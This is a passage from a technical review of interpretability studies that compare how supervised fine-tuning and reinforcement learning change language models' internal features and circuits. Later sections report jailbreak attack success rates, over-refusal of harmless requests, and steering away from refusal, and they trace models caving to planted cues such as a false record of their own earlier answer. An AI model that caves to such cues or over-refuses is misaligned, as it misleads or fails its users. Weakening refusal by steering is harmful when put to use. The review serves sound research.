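Measurements of activations reflect a model's computation more directly than measurements of weights, but they can also give very different impressions of how much has changed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B with SFT on four separate tasks and compared activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. After training on sentence-reasoning problems, activations in a late layer had an average similarity of 0.96 to the original ones. When Chopra converted the same activations into sparse-autoencoder features, the similarity was only 0.56.

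Both numbers are correct. Raw activations may look alike because they share a few large components, while a small shift can switch sparse features on or off. A claim that RL "preserves representations" therefore needs a comparison with SFT on the same measure, which Chopra's study can't provide because it has no RL runs.

Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues compare the two methods in *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*. They trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct, and the probes tended to be more accurate for RL models. They also found that removing information from later layers did more damage in RL models, while in SFT models all layers mattered about equally. But they wanted to explain why RL models are better at mathematics, so the models weren't matched in behaviour. Probe accuracy can also depend on how often a model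 is right. If a model answers 90% of problems correctly, a probe that always predicts "correct" is 90% accurate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the training signal.

### One dictionary for three models

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns features from a single model. If researchers train one autoencoder on an SFT model and another on an RL model, feature 2,026 in the first may be unrelated to feature 2,026 in the second. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for several models at once.

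Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, built a crosscoder for a base model $O$, an SFT model $S$ and an RL model $R$. All three models process the same text. At each token $x$, the crosscoder combines their activations $a^{(i)}(x)$ into one list of feature strengths:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in \{O,S,R\}} W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{(i)}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

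The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so many features can be inactive. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same list, using a separate decoder for each model:

$$\hat a^{(i)}(x) = W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that discourages the use of many features. Each feature $k$ has one decoder vector per model, $W^{(i)}_{\text{dec},k}$. If the feature helps to rebuild the SFT model's activations but not the others', its SFT vector will be large and its other two vectors small. The model attribution score turns this into a proportion:

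$$\text{MAS}_S(k) = \frac{\|W^{(S)}_{\text{dec},k}\|_1}{\|W^{(O)}_{\text{dec},k}\|_1 + \|W^{(S)}_{\text{dec},k}\|_1 + \|W^{(R)}_{\text{dec},k}\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A feature with decoder sizes of 1, 3 and 1 for the base, SFT and RL models has scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. An evenly shared feature scores one third for each model. For comparisons between a trained model and its base, Shi and colleagues use a similar ratio with two models, where 0.5 means evenly shared and 1 means unique to the trained model.

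A high score doesn't prove that a feature exists in only one model. The penalty grows with the size of every decoder vector, so training can shrink a vector almost to zero when a model uses the feature only weakly. The scores also depend on the text given to the models. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and half was general text. A model that had learned to imitate a strong reasoning model might stand out more on the reasoning text than on the general text.

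### A pair matched on mathematics only

Shi and colleagues trained SFT and RL models from the same base, Qwen3-4B-Base in one case and Qwen2.5-7B in another, using 47,000 mathematics problems and one pass through the data. They later repeated the analysis with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SFT and RL used the same problems but different responses, although the paper describes the training data as identical. For RL, the models wrote their own responses and GRPO rewarded correct final answers. For SFT, the much larger Qwen3-32B wrote the responses, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. The SFT learning rate was again 50 times the RL rate.

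The Qwen2.5-7B models show how little a match on one test can guarantee. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| HeadQA | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |

The SFT and RL models differ by 2.2 points on MATH500, which is within sampling error for 500 problems. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, they differ by 46 points. The RL model's score stayed close to the base model's, while the SFT model's fell to not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

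Such a large fall could mean that the model lost common-sense knowledge, or that it can no longer answer this kind of question in the expected form. Results from the smaller model pair suggest that form matters. Qwen3-4B-Base scored only 20.1% on CommonsenseQA before any training, the level expected from guessing, and RL on mathematics raised this to 50.5%. Mathematics problems are unlikely to teach everyday facts, so the model probably already knew many of them and RL made it better at giving its answer.

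In all the models, most features were shared about evenly with the base. SFT produced many features strongly specific to the SFT model, with two-model scores above 0.8 and some close to 1. A noticeable number of features also belonged almost entirely to the base model, which suggests that SFT had suppressed them. RL led to far fewer features of either kind. The three-model crosscoder gave the same result for both Qwen models, and the Llama models showed a similar pattern.

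These distributions fit the CommonsenseQA scores, since the model with more altered features also lost more of its old abilities. However, one model copied a teacher at a high learning rate, while the other learned from its own attempts at a low rate. An SFT run on the base model's own correct responses could help show which of these differences matters, but the study did not include one.

### Features that come and go during training

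Shi and colleagues also saved each model five times during training and trained a separate crosscoder to compare each saved version with the base. They listed the 50 features most specific to each version. In the SFT model, many features from the first list remained on the list to the end. In the RL model, successive lists barely overlapped until late in training. They conclude that SFT settles early on a fixed set of features, while RL keeps reorganising its features.

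The RL result has a simpler explanation. Since RL produced few strongly specific features, most of its top 50 probably had scores close to those of many other features, and tiny changes could then reshuffle the list. The SFT model has features that score clearly higher than the rest, so its list should be more stable even if both models change at the same rate.

The comparison also relies on matching features between separately trained crosscoders. Shi and colleagues warn that such crosscoders can give the same number to different features, which is why they built the three-model version. Any mismatch would reduce the overlap. The stable SFT list suggests that the matching worked reasonably well for SFT, but the changing RL list doesn't show that RL was reorganising the model.

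### Switching features off and turning them up

To link features to behaviour, Shi and colleagues took the five non-mathematical tests in the table and selected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. For each test, they found the features that were more active in the RL model at the last token of the question. Some pairs of tests shared more than 80% of these features. All five tests shared 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B.

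They then set these features to zero in the RL models and, separately, fixed them at a high value in the base models. They also tried both interventions on LogiQA and PIQA, two tests they hadn't used to choose the features. The table gives the resulting loss or gain in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points.

| Test | RL 4B, features off | RL 7B, features off | Base 4B, features up | Base 7B, features up |
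|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

The researchers interpret these results as showing that a small set of features controls generalisation across tasks. The features do affect the answers, but the effects are hard to interpret because the researchers selected only questions that the RL models had answered correctly and the base models had answered incorrectly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the RL models' scores and only raise the base models' scores.

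Some of the gains are no larger than a random change of answer could produce. On a four-option test such as OpenBookQA, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, while the larger base model gained 12.5 points. PIQA has only two options, so any answer a base model changed because of the intervention had to become correct. The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are harder to explain by chance. The paper reports no control with equally strong changes to random features.

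Another possible explanation for the overlap between tests is that the shared features help a model to choose an option rather than to generalise from mathematics to other subjects. All seven tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers selected features at the point where the model is about to answer. This explanation would fit the 4B base model's score on CommonsenseQA. The experiment doesn't explain the SFT model's collapse on that test, because the researchers didn't check whether SFT had weakened these features or whether restoring them would recover the score.

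### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect of training by steering the base model. They studied nine pairs, each of a base model and a "thinking model", which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Four of the thinking models were trained with RL, four with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and one with SFT followed by RL.

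The method has three steps:

1. The researchers train a very small sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features act as categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. They run the thinking model's text through the base model and find the tokens where the two models would write something different. For each category, they train a steering vector that pushes the base model towards the thinking model's choice. A small network sets the strength of the push.
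3. To solve a new problem, both models process the text written so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the thinking model's activations select a category, and the base model writes the token under the influence of that category's vector.

The hybrid's score is then compared with the scores of both original models:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

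A recovery of 100% means steering made up the whole difference. Venhoff and colleagues argue that if a few vectors in the base model are enough, it must already be able to carry out the reasoning steps, and training has mainly taught it when to use them. They report an average recovery of about 76% for RL and 11% for SFT.

The averages of 76% for RL and 11% for SFT don't cover the same tests. The 76% covers three sets of mathematics problems, but the published scores give 11% for SFT only if one of those sets is left out. RL recovers much more than SFT either way. Over all three sets, RL recovers 76% and SFT about 8%, and over the two sets that give SFT 11%, RL recovers about 78%.

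The pairs also differ in their base models. The RL models all started from general Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The SFT group includes a Llama model and a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, and for both of these recovery was close to zero or negative. In the smallest RL pair, the thinking model was only about 9 points better than its base on MATH500, so there was little to recover. The fairest comparison is between the three thinking models that came from Qwen2.5-32B. Their results on MATH500 were:

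| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's text | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% | 22.7% |

The two models start from the same base model and reach similar final scores. For reasons that are uncertain, adding a few steering vectors to the base model recovers about four times as large a share of the RL model's gain as of the SFT model's.

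To test whether the vectors mattered, the researchers replaced parts of the hybrid for two of the RL models. The full method recovered about 77% of the difference, averaged over two tests. Choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base models. The gain therefore doesn't come only from knowing where the two models disagree. The researchers didn't run these checks on the SFT models.

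Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use existing reasoning mechanisms, while SFT on a teacher's text adds new ones. The evidence is stronger for the claim about RL, at least for mathematics and for these models. However, the hybrid still needs the thinking model to run alongside it and choose the categories. The base model can carry out the steps, but the experiment doesn't show how the RL model has learned to choose them.

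The SFT half is weaker because low recovery could have other causes. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail to find the right vectors for SFT models. Differences in style could also lower recovery, because the vectors are trained to reproduce the thinking model's next token whether it matters to the reasoning or only to the wording. R1-Distill-32B had learned to write like DeepSeek-R1, and it disagreed with the base model about twice as often as the RL model did. A handful of vectors might fail to reproduce all of those differences even if the base model already had the underlying reasoning steps.

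*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* supports this alternative. Its crosscoder analysis suggests that SFT on written reasoning repurposes some of the base model's existing features and suppresses others, without creating new reasoning abilities. Preventing training from changing the shared features stopped the model from learning to reason, while protecting the features found only in the base model did not. Steering the base model with the features identified as responsible for reasoning improved its performance by only 3.46%, which is modest evidence that the abilities were already present.

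QwQ-32B was trained with SFT and then RL, but its recovery was almost the same as that of the model trained with SFT alone. If RL always produced a model that a few vectors could reproduce, QwQ's recovery should be closer to that of Open-Reasoner-Zero. Its earlier training on demonstrations may matter more here than the method that came last. The comparison lacks a model trained by SFT on its own correct responses. High recovery for that model would suggest that the teacher's text causes the gap, while low recovery would suggest that the SFT signal itself does.

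## Which components carry the behaviour

Researchers find the attention heads and MLPs that produce a behaviour by disturbing one component at a time and measuring the effect on the output. Doing this with an SFT model and an RL model that behave alike could show whether the two rely on the same components. No study covered here makes quite that comparison. In each, either the RL model was trained from the SFT model, the models behave differently, or SFT is compared with preference optimisation rather than RL.

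### Patching and its shortcut

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect and a number that measures the behaviour. Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of France, the corrupted prompt asks for the capital of Italy, and the metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The method then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
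2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activation of every component.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one, let the later layers recompute, and record the new metric.

A component's effect is the change in the metric after patching its activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the metric is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch, the component accounts for half the difference in the metric between the prompts. Researchers also patch from the clean run into the corrupted one, or set the activation to zero, which is a form of ablation.

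The third step needs a separate run for every component, and a small language model can have hundreds of attention heads. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects at once from the gradient of the metric $m$ with respect to each activation $a$:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose an activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient at the clean value is 0.4. The estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. The calculation takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components there are.

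The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations. It fails when the relationship is curved, and the risk grows with the distance between the activations. If the metric in this example were $0.4(a-1.5)^2$, its gradient at 2.0 would still be 0.4, but the metric would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, a true effect of +0.3. The estimate would therefore have the wrong size and sign. The estimate can also miss a large effect if the gradient is near zero at the clean value.

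Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) warn in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that attribution patching can get the sign of an effect wrong, so they use it only to shortlist attention heads and then measure those heads' effects with activation patching. Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the example, the gradient rises steadily from −0.8 to 0.4, so its average is −0.2. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −1.5, gives the correct effect of +0.3.

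Even exact patching can make a component look less important than it is, because other components may compensate for the change. The result also applies only to the chosen prompts and metric, so a head that matters for one pair of prompts may have no effect on another.

### Stronger connections after RL

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a version of attribution patching to compare four pairs of published models with about 7 billion parameters. They scored edges rather than components. An edge is one component's contribution, through the residual stream, to the input of a later one, and its score estimates how much the model's loss would change if that contribution were removed.

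The researchers scored the edges on mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved, with answers of similar length. They calculated three statistics from the scores. "Activation intensity" is the average size of the edge scores. "Information complexity" is the entropy of their distribution, which is higher when the scores are spread over a wider range. Kurtosis is high when a few edges have extreme scores. The table gives the values before and after the final training stage on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

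| Starting model | Training added | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, after SFT | GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.14 → 0.32 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral, after SFT | PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.17 → 0.27 | 316 → 218 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, after SFT | GRPO | 6.71 → 7.72 | 0.16 → 0.26 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5, after SFT | DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 781 → 673 |

(These figures use the longest excerpts of the models' answers that fitted in memory.)

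PPO and GRPO raised the average score by 13% to 20% and left the scores less concentrated in a few edges. The same pattern mostly held on two other sets of problems, with some exceptions when the researchers used only the first few tokens of each answer. After DPO, the average score hardly changed, and entropy rose in some tests and fell in others. But kurtosis fell in every test, as it usually did after online RL, so DPO partly fits the pattern. The study has only one DPO pair, and it starts from a different model than the other three.

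Zhang and colleagues compare each RL model with the SFT model it was trained from, so their results show what changed when training continued with RL, not how SFT and RL compare from the same starting point. Further SFT on the same problems might have raised the scores as well. The researchers suggest that SFT concentrates a model's activity on a few edges, but they didn't measure the models before SFT. They also scored each model on its own answers, so some of the difference could come from the text. They had only one trained model per recipe, so they couldn't measure variation between runs the way Chen and colleagues did with their rerun band.

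Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to sampling. During online RL the model tries many solutions, which they think activates little-used pathways. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the sampled text more random. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2% at 0.6 but levelled off at around 36.5% at 1.0. Intensity and entropy also peaked higher at 0.6.

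Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that stronger and more varied pathways cause the improvement. However, temperature affects everything the model learns, so a model that learned less could simply have changed less internally. The result is also hard to reconcile with their explanation, because the more varied sampling produced the smaller internal change. They reply that sampling at a temperature of 1.0 was too noisy to be useful.

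A strong signal inside a model isn't necessarily responsible for the model's improvement. In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish how active a component is from how much it controls the answer, because a component may add a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that hardly affects the answer. To measure control, they multiply each component's output by a gate, which is normally 1, and calculate how quickly the log-probability of a correct response changes as the gate's value changes.

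They then measured how similar the pattern across components was between task types, with 100% meaning the same proportions for every type. The similarity was about 99.6% for activity. For control, it was 82.8% in a model trained with GRPO. Different tasks can therefore activate nearly the same components but depend on them to different degrees.

Their measure doesn't isolate the effect of training either. The original model's log-probability doesn't change when the gate moves, so subtracting it doesn't affect the result. A component that was equally important before RL would still get a high score, so here too researchers need the same measurement on the base model.

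### How much of a circuit survives

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training. They trained it on science questions with SFT and with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, then looked for the attention heads each model used to answer chemistry questions. They use "differential circuit vulnerability" to mean how much more a circuit degrades under one method than the other.

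One method learns a mask over all the heads instead of patching them one by one. The mask gives each head a value between 0 and 1, which sets how its activation on the original question is mixed with its activation on an altered question, such as one about a different molecule. Training adjusts the mask to make the altered question's answer more likely while selecting as few heads as possible. The selected heads form the circuit.

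| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Share of the base circuit retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | 51.6% | 100% |
| SFT | about 265 | 46.0% | 52% |
| RL | about 296 | 51.4% | about 68% |

These circuits are so large that two of them would overlap considerably by chance. A random set of 265 heads, the size of the SFT circuit, would include about 46% of the original circuit, and a random set of 296, the size of the RL circuit, would include about 51%. The SFT circuit's 52% overlap is only about 6 percentage points above chance, and the RL circuit's 68% is about 17 points above. RL still kept more of the original circuit, but part of the gap comes from the RL circuit being larger. A second mask search on the original model would help as a baseline, since two searches on the same model may not select the same heads.

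At low scores on the new task, SFT and RL preserved similar amounts of the circuit. The gap appeared as the models learned more and reached 15.8 points at the highest scores. Models trained with SFT learned faster and lost more of their older abilities. But Rojas Nunez and colleagues used chemistry questions to find the heads and measured forgetting on other tests, such as common-sense reasoning and programming, so the survival of a chemistry circuit doesn't show that the circuits for those other skills survived.

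The main difficulty is that the starting point of the RL run is unclear. Rojas Nunez and colleagues' method description says that they first trained the SFT model and then refined it with Dr.GRPO. If so, the higher overlap after RL would mean that RL brought back heads that had dropped out of the circuit during SFT, rather than leaving the circuit alone. Yet their training curves show both methods starting with 100% of the original circuit, which would fit two separate runs from the original model. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and "preserves" is accurate only if RL started from the original model.

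The order of training also affects how to interpret the most surprising result. The RL model kept more of the circuit than the SFT model did, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. This is a counterexample to the idea that RL changes a model's internals less because it stays closer in KL. But if the RL model had already been through SFT, its larger KL divergence would be no surprise, because it had received more training. The overlap would then be the more interesting result, because further training had moved the outputs away from the original model while bringing the circuit back towards it.

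### Heads that appear during training

A circuit can also gain attention heads. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for what they call emergent heads, which are in a trained model's circuit but not in the comparison model's. To find them, they used edge attribution with integrated gradients on AIME 2024 competition problems and kept the highest-scoring edges.

Their baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, had 56 heads in its circuit. They trained it with SFT and with GRPO on the same problem set, OpenR1-Math-220k, and ran GRPO again on GSM8K. They also examined a published model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's responses.

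| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 |

Park and colleagues mapped the circuit every 100 training steps in the SFT and GRPO runs. In the SFT run, half of the new heads were in the circuit by step 100, and nearly all of them stayed to the end. In the GRPO runs, heads entered and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The researchers describe SFT as steadily adding heads and GRPO as searching for useful ones. They report little overlap between the heads that the two methods added, although two of the five heads they list as examples for each method on OpenR1 are the same.

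However, the counts depend on a cut-off. A head "emerges" when one of its edges enters the highest-scoring set, even if that edge's score rose only slightly. As with Shi and colleagues' lists of RL-specific features, small fluctuations near the cut-off could therefore explain the turnover under GRPO, without any search.

The prompts may also have contributed to the differences. To elicit typical behaviour, Park and colleagues included the opening words of an answer in each prompt. Ordinary models got a formal opening such as "To determine", while reasoning models got an informal one such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some heads may have entered the circuit because of the prompt's wording rather than because training had created a new way to solve the problem.

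Switching the heads off is a more direct test, but the results conflict. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the distilled models. Each test switched off about 5 to 10 heads.

| Model and heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, heads specific to the baseline | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
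| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, heads specific to the baseline | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the small model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score. But removing heads from the baseline's circuit lowered scores more on two of the four tests, and removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced all four scores to zero. In the larger model, three of the four scores rose when the emergent heads were removed. The AIME score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

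In the researchers' own SFT model, switching off about 10 emergent heads brought every score close to zero. The heads may be essential to the model's reasoning, but the trivia result shows that losing a few heads can disable a model of this size for other reasons. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would help distinguish between these explanations.

For GRPO, Park and colleagues adjusted the emergent heads in the baseline model. Strengthening them by 30% raised its MATH score from 56 to 60. Halving their strength raised the MATH score to 63 but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%. Since the MATH score rose with either change, the experiment doesn't show whether the heads help with that task. The evidence that SFT and GRPO produce different patterns of change is therefore stronger than the evidence that the emergent heads are responsible for the reasoning.

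### Refusal under SFT and preference optimisation

Refusal is convenient to trace because models usually begin refusals with one of a few standard phrases. Nguyen and colleagues taught refusal to the pretrained-only base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, using ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. They left out online RL because its changing data would have confounded the comparison, so the results cover only SFT and preference optimisation.

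The models aren't matched in behaviour. The table gives three percentages for each model. Two are attack success rates, or how often the model gave a harmful response, on the WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT test sets. The third is the over-refusal rate, or how often the model refused harmless requests that look dangerous, on the XSTest set.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
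| Pretraining only | 55.5 / 65.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 72.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 33.3 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 / 34.3 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 31.0 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 7.4 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 6.7 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 7.9 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 1.2 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 0.0 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 3.8 / 32.0 |

Gemma trained with ORPO gave a harmful response to 3.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 44.2% after SFT. Internal differences between these models may therefore only reflect what they refuse. (The paper's summary credits SFT with reasoning with the largest fall in attack success, but the rates are lowest for ORPO in all three models.)

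To find a refusal direction, the researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then took the difference. SFT, ORPO and SFT with reasoning all moved this direction away from the base model's. In every model, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

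Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not only the data, shapes how a model computes refusal. But the two forms of SFT use the same loss and train on different text, while SFT and ORPO use different losses. The greatest difference therefore corresponds to a change in the training text. Timing may even explain it, because the Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning write out their reasoning before they answer, so the refusal needn't be determined by the end of the prompt. ORPO also used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, which makes the effect of the loss harder to isolate.

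Patching results differed for each base model. A positive effect means a component promotes refusal, and a negative effect means it works against refusal.

- In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 worked against refusal under all three methods, with effects of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After SFT with reasoning, the largest effect was +0.90, in the MLP of layer 31.
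- In Gemma, all the tested components promoted refusal to a similar degree after SFT and ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47. After SFT with reasoning, the effects were uneven and the MLPs mattered most.
- In Qwen, MLPs dominated under every method.

The same change of method can thus move the behaviour between types of component in one model but not in another. The rankings also vary in reliability. When the researchers resampled the prompts for Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.93 after SFT with reasoning, but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. Low correlations are expected if the components have nearly equal effects, but a list of the "top" components in those two models is then not very informative. Even two evaluations of the same Gemma ORPO model gave different results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

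To test whether these measurements could be used to change refusal, the researchers added the refusal direction either at the five layers where it was largest or at the five layers with the largest patching effects. In Gemma after SFT with reasoning, steering the first set of layers lowered attack success by 18.8 percentage points, and steering the second set lowered it by 5.8. In Qwen after SFT, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. The layers with the largest patching effects are therefore not necessarily the best places to intervene. One possible reason is that a change made in an earlier layer passes through more of the model's remaining layers.

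How much steering reduced accuracy depended more on the base model than on the training method. Under strong steering, Llama's accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions fell to between 0% and 4%, whichever method had trained it, while Gemma's barely changed. In Gemma trained with ORPO, steering away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% and only slightly increased attack success. Steering single attention heads worked poorly and made Llama repeat itself.

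### A circuit older than post-training

*Thinking Sparks!* and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* both emphasise what training adds or reshapes. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced a behaviour whose main components were already present after pretraining. They studied multiple-choice prompts containing a cue, such as "I think the answer is B", that points to a wrong option. They count a model as caving if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the wrong option with it.

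The researchers used four types of cue, including a suggestion from the user and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. They ranked each model's attention heads by how many answers they could correct by replacing that head's output with its output on the prompt without the cue. Doing this to the top eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the caving across the four types in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

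If post-training had produced this behaviour by changing the heads' weights, restoring the old weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the most important heads into the post-trained model, and caving barely changed. The difference in caving therefore does not lie in those particular weights. However, the heads still received input from the post-trained model's other layers, which might have changed what the heads did.

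Prompt format partly explains why base models can seem not to cave. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text they caved often. On questions that both the base and trained versions of a model could answer in plain text, post-training reduced caving in four of the six model families. Comparing the two versions in a format that only one has learned can therefore make a mechanism the base model already had look new. Some of Park and colleagues' emergent heads could likewise have existed in the base model.

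A small amount of SFT was enough to make the mechanism work in the chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no cues. It then caved at least as much as a model that had received SFT on 939,000 examples. Patching eight heads identified in a different post-trained Llama model reversed 54% to 73% of this caving. Even without training, putting eight ordinary chat exchanges before the question raised the base model's caving from 0.22 to 0.69 on a selected set of questions. SFT can therefore produce a behaviour absent from its data by teaching the model a format in which existing heads become active.

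The study also follows two public training pipelines, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, from DPO to a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards. The researchers measured how strongly a model reacts to the cue by how much the cue raises the probability of the wrong option. This increase was larger after RL in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was the 70B Tulu model, in which RL had changed the weights 1/45 as much as in the 8B model.

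To find where the change occurred, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the DPO and RL versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They ran one version normally, but made each head in six middle layers attend to tokens in the proportions the other version used on the same prompt. When prompts contained cues suggesting an answer, the swap moved the model's reaction to the cues 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. It worked in both directions, so attention in those layers accounts for much of the difference between the two versions.

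The first control experiment for Tulu did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. Some random sets of six layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference, as much as the chosen layers did. All of those sets included layer 17, which contains one of the heads that patching had identified. For each pipeline, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that excluded the layers with known roles, and each set moved less than 30%. The circuit can therefore be changed at more than one point, which weakens the claim that the six chosen layers are special but not the claim that the effect runs through this circuit.

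This is the clearest causal evidence here on what a stage of online RL changes inside a model, but it covers only multiple-choice answers in one pair of models from each pipeline. The heads had only a modest effect when models answered in their own words. Like Zhang and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues compare an RL model with the model it started from, so the stronger reaction to cues could come from the RL signal, the problems used in that stage, or further training of any kind. Meta's instruction-tuned model, which started from the same Llama base as Tulu 3, reacted less to cues than Tulu's final model did, so the strength of the reaction depends on the whole training recipe.

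## Reliance on the wording and cues of the prompt

The attention heads that Gupta and colleagues traced respond to a suggested answer in the prompt. A trained behaviour can also depend on the prompt in other ways, and researchers can detect most of them without examining the model's internals, by changing the text and comparing the outputs. Even behaviour-matched models may therefore give different outputs when someone rewords the instruction.

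### Ways to rely on a prompt

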